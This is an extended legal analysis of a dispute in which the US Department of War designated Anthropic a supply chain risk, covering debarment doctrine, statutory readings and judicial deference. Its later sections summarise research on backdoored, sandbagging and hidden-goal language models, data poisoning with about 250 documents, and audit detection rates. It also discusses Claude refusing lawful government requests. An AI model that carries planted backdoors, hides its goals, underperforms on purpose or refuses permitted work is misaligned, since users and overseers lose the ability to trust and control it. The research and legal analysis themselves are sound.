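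A suspension notice is of little use if it is too vague to answer. In *Transco Security v. Freeman* (1981), GSA had suspended a guard company over "billing irregularities" without giving enough detail for the company to identify the bills in question. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that GSA did not need to hold a hearing before the suspension. But it held that a company must receive enough information to gather evidence in its defence.

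In *Friedler v. GSA* (2017), a federal district court in Washington applied similar reasoning to the final decision. It set aside a debarment because the notice had not given the company a chance to answer the grounds on which the official relied. Judge Lin cited the case in August 2026 when she contrasted ordinary debarment with Section 3252, which lacks the same protections. She supposed that Congress had left them out because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors without due process rights.

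The rule in *Friedler* would have mattered in the Anthropic dispute. In court, the Department relied on an internal memorandum that Amodei sent to employees on 27 February, in which he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal with the Department "safety theater". According to the Department's index, a news outlet published it on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. The memorandum may help explain why officials still distrusted Anthropic later, but it cannot explain a decision they had already made. To rely on it under Subpart 9.4, they would have had to put it in a notice and let Anthropic respond.

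These rulings may become more important if the regulation shrinks. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a separate proposal under which each section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the FAR Council renewed it. Much of the detail in Subpart 9.4, including the 30-day reply period, comes from regulation rather than statute. If those details expired, the constitutional minimum would still apply, but companies would have to go to court more often to find out what it is.

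### Debarment in all but name

An agency may try to avoid this procedure by refusing to award a vendor contracts without formally debarring it. In *Art-Metal v. Solomon* (1978), GSA had held up awards to an office furniture maker after criticism of its products in the press and Congress, although the company was submitting the lowest bids. GSA had neither suspended nor debarred the company, but a federal court in Washington treated the blanket refusal as a de facto debarment and ordered GSA to stop.

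In *Trifax v. District of Columbia* (2003), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit found no de facto debarment. Trifax supplied health workers to the city government and lost several contracts after a critical report by the city's inspector general. The court ruled against it because it had won other city contracts after the report. A formal ban would have required due process, but officials may take a bad report into account when they choose among bidders.

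The distinction depends on whether the government has ruled out future contracts with a company or only chosen another vendor. In *TLT Construction v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims said a company can prove the former with either an agency's statement that it will award the company no more contracts or conduct that demonstrates the same thing. The president's post about Anthropic fits the first description unusually well, since he wrote that the government "will not do business with them again". If several agencies had each dropped Claude after their own review, their decisions would have looked more like those in *Trifax*.

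The Section 4713 designation is harder to describe as a disguised debarment, because Congress authorised it separately. That section allows, among other measures, a finding that a supplier is not responsible because of supply chain risk. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, debarment is only one of several ways a company can become ineligible. The regulation also covers companies that are ineligible under other statutes, and it has a separate subpart for supply chain orders under the 2018 act. So the trade associations cannot rely only on the resemblance between the two measures. They have to show that the Department used the security power without meeting that power's conditions, or that the Constitution required more.

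### What an AI vendor would have to do wrong

Debarment also requires a cause, a limitation the analogy can obscure. A company that declines a contract term has not broken it, because the company never agreed to it. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" and then trained Claude to refuse lawful requests, it could have faced debarment for wilful failure to perform. Repeated refusals might also count as unsatisfactory performance if the contract required the model to answer. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention look like a weak example of this, since Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

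Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, asserted an approval role over operations, used the negotiations for publicity and questioned how the military had used Claude. The first two are bargaining positions, and criticising the Department in public is speech. Only the last complaint concerned an existing contract. Michael wrote that the military's use was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service", so Anthropic might have breached a contract by blocking it, but he identified no step the company took to do so.

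The Department's best ground for debarment would have been the catch-all. It could have argued that present responsibility covers reliability as well as honesty, and that the company's wish for a say in military operations made it unreliable as the maker of future models. Courts give debarring officials wide discretion, so this argument would have had some chance. But the catch-all requires a serious or compelling cause, and a company that openly states its limits before signing has accurately told the agency what it will and will not do. If stating such limits justified debarment, any failed negotiation over an important term could end in a government-wide ban.

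Selling a model that nobody can fully inspect also fits the list poorly. The Department conceded that rival models are just as opaque, so the same reasoning would apply to every company that might replace Anthropic. An agency that doubts a product should test it. Part 9, which the law firm Schwabe reproduced in *Part 9* (2025), has separate rules on qualification requirements, under which an agency can make suppliers demonstrate that a product meets a standard before they compete for a contract.

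A vendor that secretly trained a model to mislead military users, while assuring the Department that it had not, would probably have committed fraud or made false statements. Evidence of this would be hard to find, but officials could suspend the vendor on adequate evidence and debar it after a conviction or, under the catch-all provision, on a preponderance of the evidence.

The government can also create new grounds by writing new contract terms. An executive order of March 2026 told agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity activities. According to GSA, the FAR Council then issued a contract clause to carry out the order and amended the model text of Part 9 to make clear that a breach may lead to suspension or debarment. The government could do the same with a clause requiring AI systems to answer all lawful requests. A vendor that signed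 the clause and broke it could then face suspension or debarment, while one that refused to sign would lose only the contract.

Supporters of debarment can accept this gap, on the grounds that if officials cannot name conduct that would justify debarring a company, they should end its contract and leave it eligible for future ones. Supporters of security designations say the gap justifies a separate power, since a supplier can be dangerous without having done anything wrong, for example when a foreign government puts pressure on its owners. The gap is therefore a good argument against debarring Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the Department could designate it.

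### Speed, secrecy and reach

In deciding whether a company is presently responsible, debarment officials consider what it is likely to do next. In *Robinson v. Cheney* (1989), the D.C. Circuit explained that they may infer future risk from past misconduct unless the company can show that it has changed. Critics also object that debarment is based on past conduct, while security officials have to prevent future harm. The critics are partly right, because officials still need past misconduct to infer that risk from. An official who fears that a company with a clean record will tamper with its next model has little basis for debarring it.

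The complaint that debarment is too slow is weaker. If the Department had sent Anthropic a notice of proposed debarment on 4 March, when it delivered the designation letter, the company's reply would have been due by 3 April. Without a dispute over material facts, the decision would normally have come by 18 May, more than three months before the Department's deadline of around 1 September for removing Anthropic's products. A fact-finding hearing would have taken longer, but the notice would have blocked new contracts in the meantime.

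Suspension also addresses part of the concern about secrecy. Officials have to describe the suspected wrongdoing well enough for the company to respond, but they need not disclose their evidence in the notice. They can also refuse a fact-finding hearing if the Justice Department advises that it would harm the government's substantial interests in pending or expected legal proceedings. That exception does not obviously cover an intelligence source when no proceedings are expected, although *Horne Brothers* left open the possibility of a national security exception.

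A suspension still requires adequate evidence of a listed cause. The Department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not tell the California court that the audit had found any. Michael's memorandum gave no technical basis for its claim that Anthropic could disable a deployed model. Under *Horne Brothers*, uncorroborated fears might have justified an investigation, but not a suspension during it.

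Debarment would also have suited the Department's purposes poorly. It would have barred Anthropic from new contracts with civilian agencies that had no dispute with it, unless each agency recorded a compelling reason to keep doing business with the company. Yet existing contracts could have continued, as could subcontracts under the off-the-shelf exemption, so removing Claude from military systems would have required separate orders.

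Subpart 9.4 is an awkward fit even for Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department. That was an other transaction agreement, and Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* reports that the FAR Council declined to extend the subpart to such agreements when amending it in January 2025. A debarment under the subpart also counts under a companion rule for grants and other nonprocurement deals, which might cover the agreement. The Department would have had to establish that it does, or simply decline to sign another one.

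## The case for security designations, and whether they require hostile intent

Debarment requires past misconduct, but a military worries about harm a supplier might cause later, perhaps in the middle of an operation, when nobody has time to install another product. Supporters of security designations therefore want officials to be able to act on a prediction, and Congress has passed two laws that let them. Courts disagree about whether the predicted harm has to come from someone hostile.

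### Why the Department did not wait for proof

The Department put its prediction in Michael's memorandum, which called Anthropic a "hostile party", according to the company's rehearing petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that by August the government had backed away from the memorandum's claim of backdoor access. The government's case then rested on what the company might do to later versions of Claude.

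Nobody can prove in advance what a company will do to a model it has not yet trained, and the government argues that it should not need such proof. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about people in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, partly because of his criminal record. The Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review the merits of the denial. It called the decision to trust somebody with secrets a "predictive judgment" and accepted that an agency may refuse clearance when in doubt. By this reasoning, the Department should not have to catch a supplier tampering with a model before removing the model from military systems.

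The comparison also weakens the Department's case, because its counterintelligence agency had already vetted Anthropic and cleared it. In June 2025 the Department and GSA authorised Claude for unclassified cloud work at the highest security levels. The California court found that the Department's records identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, although both usage restrictions had applied throughout. The Department could reasonably change its prediction if the facts changed, but the new facts were mostly a failed negotiation and a public quarrel, so it had to explain why these made a vetted company dangerous.

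The Department's better argument is that it, and no private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform, as the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises it. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's character. Joel Thayer, who filed the America First Policy Institute's brief in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

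The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Accepting the prohibitions could still be a problem for the Department, because it is hard to decide what they cover. If Claude ranked targets for an officer who had a few seconds to approve each strike, reasonable people could disagree about whether this was autonomous warfare, and a vendor with a contractual prohibition would have a say in the answer. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Department had already faced this problem in the dispute over whether the prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

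Suppliers have withheld lawful functions in wartime before. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a request to extend Starlink, his company SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, where it would have helped Ukraine attack the Russian fleet. He said openly that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, but for the people planning the attack, the effect was the same as sabotage. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, responded that the US military would need assurances of availability before relying on commercial systems in operations. The episode supports the Department's worry, but Kendall's answer was better contracts, and the Department kept buying from SpaceX.

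Agencies do need dependable suppliers, but that need alone does not call for a security power when an agency can refuse to buy. An early analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, similarly argued that Claude gave cause for concern about vendor reliability but that the designation went beyond what the statute authorises.

### How the two statutes work

Congress wrote the provision behind Section 3252 in 2010 and reused much of its wording for Section 4713 in 2018. Much of the dispute comes from a few words that Congress changed.

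| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
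| What officials may protect | National security systems | Information technology, telecommunications and services that include them |
| Whose advice the decision needs | Procurement or other relevant officials, whom the Secretary must consult | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, who must make a joint recommendation |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus which purchases the decision covers |
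| Notice to Congress | Required, with the milder measures officials considered and why they rejected them | The same, though an urgent national security interest can delay it |
| Court of review | An ordinary federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

The joint recommendation under Section 4713 gives officials outside a dispute some part in the decision. Michael, by contrast, had spent three months negotiating with Anthropic when he wrote the memorandum on its risks. In the California case, the Department conceded procedural errors under Section 3252, and the court found that they were not harmless.

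A finding gives officials narrower powers than the label "supply chain risk" suggests. They can exclude a supplier from a purchase for failing security criteria, and they can stop a prime contractor from using the supplier on work for the agency. Under Section 3252, the Secretary can also withhold the reasons, and the vendor then cannot contest the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract award.

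The 2018 act also created a route that can cover many agencies at once. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from across the government, can recommend an order excluding or removing a product. The secretary of homeland security decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defence for the Department and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The legal press reported the first such order in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. It reportedly came from the director of national intelligence and bound only the intelligence agencies. Hegseth did not use this route against Anthropic, and under Section 4713 he needed no recommendation from the council.

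### The ban on contractors' other business

Neither statute lets the Department tell a contractor whom to deal with outside its government work, but Hegseth did so in his post of 27 February. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* observed soon afterwards that his wording appeared to announce a decision he had already made.

That observation mattered in court because judges generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes an agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. If the post had only announced a plan, Anthropic would have had to wait for the formal documents, which did not repeat the whole ban. Judge Lin held that the post was final agency action, exceeded the Secretary's statutory authority and was contrary to law. She called it a secondary boycott, which is pressure on third parties to stop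 dealing with the target of a dispute.

If contractors had followed the ban exactly, Google and Amazon Web Services would have had to stop doing business with a company they partly own or give up their military contracts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names them as the two shareholders with 10% or more of its stock, and both sell cloud services to the Department.

Supporters of the designation can reject the ban without undermining their reading of the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive it. But the ban somewhat weakens the Department's case. The Secretary had to find that no milder measure would deal with the risk, and he had announced the ban, which went far beyond what the law allows, a few days before he signed that finding. This makes it harder to believe that he looked for the mildest measure that would work.

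### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

To use Section 4713, the Department had to fit Anthropic's conduct into a two-part definition. There must be a risk that somebody will do something to a product, and they must do it "so as to" interfere with how the product works or with the information on it.

The majority gave the two key verbs their ordinary dictionary meanings. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, gives the definitions. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, and the majority wrote that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks is enough, because the company has arranged the model's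 design so that it will not perform them.

The link between Anthropic's contract terms and "manipulate" is less direct than this suggests. Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways: through training, through tools that monitor use, and through a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the monitoring tool cannot block anything, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were in the usage policy. A contract term does not change a model's design, so the Department needed some reason to think that Anthropic would build its terms into the model.

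The D.C. Circuit majority found that reason in how the company trains Claude. Anthropic has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles the company wrote that covers values such as privacy and political freedom. A company that trains its values into a model might well train it to refuse uses the company considers wrong, but this is an inference about future versions.

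At argument in May, the two judges in the majority had suggested a broader ground. Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit every large language model. When the judges summarised their holding in September, they relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. That limits the ruling only a little, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

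The wording of Section 4713 gives the majority real support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted function. If every item already required malice, the word would add nothing. The phrase "extract data" also doesn't specify a motive. Suppose a vendor discloses in its published terms that its software sends users' files to servers abroad. The vendor has deceived nobody and may intend no harm, but a security official would still be right to keep the product off a military network.

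The majority's reading does not turn every defect into a supply chain risk, because the maker must have meant to limit the product's function. A battery that fails in the cold denies soldiers the use of a radio, but nobody designed it "so as to" do that. Both sides can accept this requirement, but they disagree about whether the maker must also be hostile or deceitful.

Judge Henderson thought the act requires hostile intent. According to CCIA, her dissent says it covers "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She applied the same rules of construction as the majority and reached the opposite result. Under the usual rule, a catch-all at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the specific items before it. Sabotage and malicious functions are inherently hostile, so "otherwise manipulate" should mean hostile manipulation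 too.

The Supreme Court recently read a catch-all this way in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which concerned a law against destroying documents to obstruct an official proceeding, or "otherwise" obstructing one. The Court held that the earlier examples limited the "otherwise" clause to interference with evidence or other things that the proceeding uses. Judge Katsas had argued for a narrow reading of the same clause when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. His approach would help Anthropic if the examples in Section 4713 have hostility in common, but "extract data" fits that pattern only if it means theft.

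The majority's definitions have a different weakness in that they exclude almost no developers. Every developer arranges and controls the design of its own product. Many also don't allow some uses, as when an ordinary software licence limits the number of users to 500. If doing these things makes a developer a supply chain risk, Congress had no reason to mention sabotage, since "manipulate" would already cover it.

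Judge Henderson's emphasis on deception seems too narrow, however. A state-owned supplier might announce that it would shut down its equipment if its government went to war with the buyer. That threat would be hostile but not deceptive, and Congress plainly wanted agencies to be able to exclude such a supplier. Requiring hostility, whether open or hidden, would fit the list better than requiring deception or requiring neither. Anthropic's conduct probably would not count as hostile, since it told the Department what it would not permit and offered to help replace Claude.

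### What Congress was worried about

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Congress passed the 2018 act to deal with hostile nation states and other bad actors, and contrasted them with an American company that has no ties to foreign adversaries. Its brief relied partly on the Senate committee report on the bill. Courthouse News reported that Judge Henderson similarly said at argument that the law was specifically crafted for hostile nations and other bad actors, and that none of these seemed to apply to Anthropic.

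The timing supports the view that a designation requires hostile intent. A little over a year before Congress acted, the government had told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because officials feared that Russian intelligence could exploit it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. He accepts that such history cannot settle a case by itself. Anthropic's brief also cites a dictionary, the Oxford English Dictionary, on "malice", "manipulation" and "sabotage", so dictionaries do not settle this case either.

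The Department can fairly reply that laws often reach beyond the problem that prompted them. The Supreme Court made this point in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), when it applied the ban on sex discrimination at work to harassment between men, which Congress had not had in mind. The drafters of the 2018 act also kept most of the older definition but changed "an adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate". Both changes make the language more neutral, and a court should hesitate to treat them as accidents.

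At least the first change has a more modest explanation. A criminal gang that steals data from a government contractor, or a disgruntled engineer at a friendly company, may not count as an adversary. "Any person" covers both, and both still mean harm. This explains "any person" better than "manipulate", so the change of verb is the Department's best evidence from the drafting. Anthropic's best evidence is that "sabotage" and "maliciously" stayed.

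### Who counts as an adversary

The Department had a harder task under Section 3252 because it had to identify an adversary. Congress did not define "adversary" in that section or write "foreign adversary", a phrase it has used elsewhere, so the Department could argue that an American company might qualify. Michael's description of Anthropic as hostile would support that argument.

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage of a system, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and bargained over them for months. She also thought the government would not have kept dealing with the company if it had really feared sabotage.

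Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713, the government did not have to prove Michael's accusations. At argument, Judge Henderson noted that Michael's memorandum attributed bad motives to Anthropic, and said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If motive does not matter, neither does the lack of such evidence. But the result is odd, because Hegseth used the reasons in the same memorandum for both designations, and its central accusation was relevant under only one of the statutes.

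Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's decision conflicts with the California ruling, but the two conflict less over the meaning of the statutes than this suggests. A judge could consistently hold that a vendor that openly restricts the use of its product is not an adversary who subverts a system under one statute, but is a person who manipulates a product under the other.

### What each side fears

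If officials had to show hostile intent, they would have to prove a company's state of mind before acting on a danger they could already see. A vendor could also avoid designation by announcing in its terms that its model will refuse certain orders, even though secretly training the model to refuse the same orders would put it at risk. The announcement would be little help to a commander whose system stops working, particularly if it was in a contract between two other companies.

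The argument is most persuasive when Claude is part of a contractor's product, because the Department may never have seen the vendor's terms. When the Department buys directly, the vendor's openness about its terms protects it, because it can read them and decline to buy. The majority's reading lets officials act on contractors' products without accusing anyone of sabotage. A clause in the prime contract could often achieve the same thing, but more slowly.

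In dissent, Judge Henderson warned that the majority's reading would reach ordinary commercial bargaining, because a contractor would become a supply chain risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department finds unreasonable. CCIA warns that the act, meant to protect against foreign espionage, could become a means of coercion in federal purchasing. Software makers routinely limit how customers may use their products, and an official who dislikes a limit could now threaten the vendor with designation as well as the loss of a contract.

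Both fears have some basis, but the second had already come true. According to the undisputed account in the California record, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with designation on 24 February, he did not tell the company that its models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. The Department was using the designation to bargain, whatever it believed about the risk.

The majority's defenders can answer that meeting the definition is not enough, because officials must also find in writing that the action is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. A designation based on a 500-user licence would fail those tests. How much the tests protect a vendor depends on how closely judges examine the findings.

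### How far judges should defer

The D.C. Circuit majority said questions involving "assessments of national security" call for "more deference" to the Department. Deference here means that judges accept an official's conclusion if the record reasonably supports it, even if they might have concluded otherwise. The court had taken the same approach in April, when it declined to pause the designation.

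The usual reasons for judges to defer to officials on national security are sound. Officials may have secret information, they bear responsibility if a system fails, and judges have no training in military risk. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted without hard proof the government's prediction that even training terrorist groups in peaceful advocacy would help them. The Court added that judges must not abandon their role, even in national security cases.

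A group of 149 former judges argued that courts should defer to officials on security matters only when the officials are judging facts, not when they are interpreting the law, according to MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026). That agrees with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency's reading is reasonable. The principle is right, but it is unclear whether the majority violated it. By CCIA's account, the majority worked through the definition in detail before applying it, so if it erred, it did so by misreading the definition, not by deferring to Hegseth's reading.

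Expert opinion was also more divided than the word "deference" implies. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defence, along with former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support weakens the idea that only people ignorant of military needs could doubt the finding. It does not show that the Department was wrong, since none of them had its current information or was responsible for the outcome.

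Judges can also withhold deference when they do not believe the reason an agency gives. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the commerce secretary could add a citizenship question to the census, but rejected his stated reason as contrived. Anthropic cited the case in its brief. Judge Lin acknowledged that she owed the government deference on weighty questions of national security, but her finding of retaliation gave her a reason to doubt the government's account. The D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliation, so it did not have that reason to scrutinize the security finding more closely.

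This disagreement about motive explains much of why the courts reached opposite results, and it shows how much the majority's reading of "manipulate" matters. If the definition requires hostility, a court has to ask for evidence of it, and a weak accusation fails for lack of that evidence. If it doesn't, a vendor has to prove retaliation or challenge the findings on necessity and milder measures, where judges defer most.

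Anthropic's petition exaggerates when it describes the result as "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, because officials must still make the findings and a court will still review them against the record. But the majority accepted "a clean break" as sufficient reason to reject milder measures, and almost any exclusion is a cleaner break than a negotiated restriction. Thayer himself says the America First Policy Institute does not want national security to become a phrase that ends judicial review. To prevent that under the majority's definition, judges would have to ask the Department which milder measures it considered and why each would have failed.

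## What counts as evidence when a model cannot be fully checked

Testing the model is the most obvious of the milder measures. Tests that reliably found tampering would let the Department buy from a company it distrusted, but no test covers everything a language model might do. The two courts disagreed about how far distrust of the vendor can substitute for the evidence that tests cannot provide.

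### The Department's technical claims

Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, that the model might drift or contain hidden backdoors, and that a later version might arrive corrupted.

The shutdown claim was the most prominent, and the government abandoned it fastest. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of an operation if the company felt that the military had crossed its red lines. In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, he called such interference "reasonably likely". In another declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government said in later briefs that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Judge Lin treated the change as evidence of pretext.

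A more charitable reading is that Michael may have misunderstood the technology and corrected himself after seeing Anthropic's evidence, as an honest official should. But Hegseth had already signed the designation with the mistaken claim as its main technical support, and he left it in place after his lawyers had abandoned the claim.

Michael also warned of "drift", writing that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Engineers use the word when a model stays the same and does worse as the world changes. For example, a model trained before a new missile enters service will not recognise its name. Michael instead described a model that changes while in use, which a deployed version of Claude cannot do. Drift in the engineers' sense is a real problem for every vendor, and the usual fix is a newer version.

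A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation. The fact that deployed models are static does not help Anthropic here, because a backdoor planted before delivery would remain. The company was helped instead by the Department's thin file. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in it on how a backdoor might get in, or on why the Department's own tests would miss one. Besides Michael's memorandum, the main document was a contractor's due diligence report dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Judge Lin found no evidence of the claimed risks there either.

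The government's case came to rest on the risk of a poisoned update. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the 30 July hearing, Parloff (2026) reports that James Harlow of the Justice Department said the Department of War can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but not a frontier model. Harlow added that each new version is a new installation, so officials have to ask every time whether the vendor has slipped in another guardrail. Judge Lin asked how this differed from buying drones, since any shipment might contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that the models are so large and opaque that even ordinary software is a poor comparison.

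She answered in her August judgment that the Department faced no emergency, because it decides when to install a new version. She added that many defence IT suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update if they wanted to, so the possibility alone does not show that any one of them is a saboteur. She also noted that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of the tests.

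The point about timing is hard to answer. The point about tests depended on what the government chose to file, and it could have filed a good deal of research showing that tests can miss planted behaviour.

### What the D.C. Circuit made of the same model

The appeals court did not dispute how Claude works. When Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training. The Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote, according to Bot Mutiny. Axios reported that Judge Katsas had made the same point at argument, saying everyone knew the model the Department would need three months later would be totally different from the one in use.

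Anthropic's strongest point in California was that a deployed model does not change, but the Washington court gave this little weight. Both courts were right on this point, because a static model is safe from interference but soon goes out of date in a fast-moving field.

The majority, though, was worried about a model that refuses to do things, while the government's case in California was about a model that somebody had secretly poisoned. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions.

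The evidence that Claude might refuse future government requests was fairly good, since it had already refused some. But refusals are also what ordinary testing finds best. Officials can find out whether a model will rank targets or sift intercepted messages by asking it to, without understanding how it works inside. Being unable to inspect a model's internals matters much more for poisoning, and the government had almost no evidence of that.

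The majority's defenders can reply that officials can't test the model on every task a war will produce, and it might refuse one that nobody thought to try. Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department similarly told the judges in May that there could be red lines in the software "that the government isn't aware of", Bloomberg Government reported. The defenders can also reply that testing reveals a refusal without removing it. If the Department depended on Claude and found that the new version would not do the work, it would have to choose between keeping an old model and making a hurried switch.

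The second reply is a good reason not to depend on one vendor, but a weaker reason to exclude a vendor, because a buyer that must replace its model every few months can compare suppliers each time and take whichever passes. The first reply is better, but the majority did not explain why Anthropic's undisclosed restrictions should worry the Department more than anyone else's.

### How often auditors find what somebody has hidden

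Researchers have measured how well audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, although the findings do not support developers who ask customers to trust their tests.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model gave answers it predicted the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even when those answers were bad for the user, and did not reveal this when questioned. Four teams then investigated. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

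A buyer is usually in the position of the fourth team. Nothing in the California judgment suggests that the Department sees Anthropic's training data.

Anthropic researchers later had an AI agent investigate the same model by itself. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties. Success in finding the behaviour varied greatly with how the researchers had planted it. Their agent did best with tools that only question the model, which is more encouraging for buyers than the earlier experiment.

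The closest match to the Department's fear is a model that quietly does a task badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, prepared five models and made some of them deliberately underperform. A separate team could not reliably tell which ones. One method brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

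None of these rates carries over directly to a military purchase. The auditors knew that somebody might have planted something, which makes people search harder, and they were mostly working on models weaker than today's. A developer that meant real harm would presumably also take more trouble to hide it than researchers who wanted a fair contest. The published rates therefore probably overstate the Department's chances against a determined saboteur, though they may understate what it could achieve with full access to the weights and better tools.

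### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad data an attacker would need to corrupt a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The training text included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text.

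Like most people in the field, the researchers had expected that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. Because the number of poisoned examples needed instead stays roughly constant, larger models may be no safer. However, the planted behaviour was harmless and easy to notice, and it is uncertain whether the same number would implant something subtler in the biggest commercial systems.

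Standard safety training does not necessarily remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The models still behaved this way after standard safety training.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for this kind of backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it would help the Department only if Anthropic or its cloud partners granted access to them. The Department could make that access a condition of purchase for every vendor, which would be a milder measure than exclusion.

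The government could fairly have used this research to show that its tests are not enough. But the poisoning study mostly describes an attack by an outsider, who needs only to get 250 pages into the text that developers collect from the web and might reach several companies at once. A developer that wanted to corrupt its own model would not need this method, because it controls all of the training. The study is therefore a reason to check every model, whether or not the buyer trusts its developer.

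### What official evaluations show

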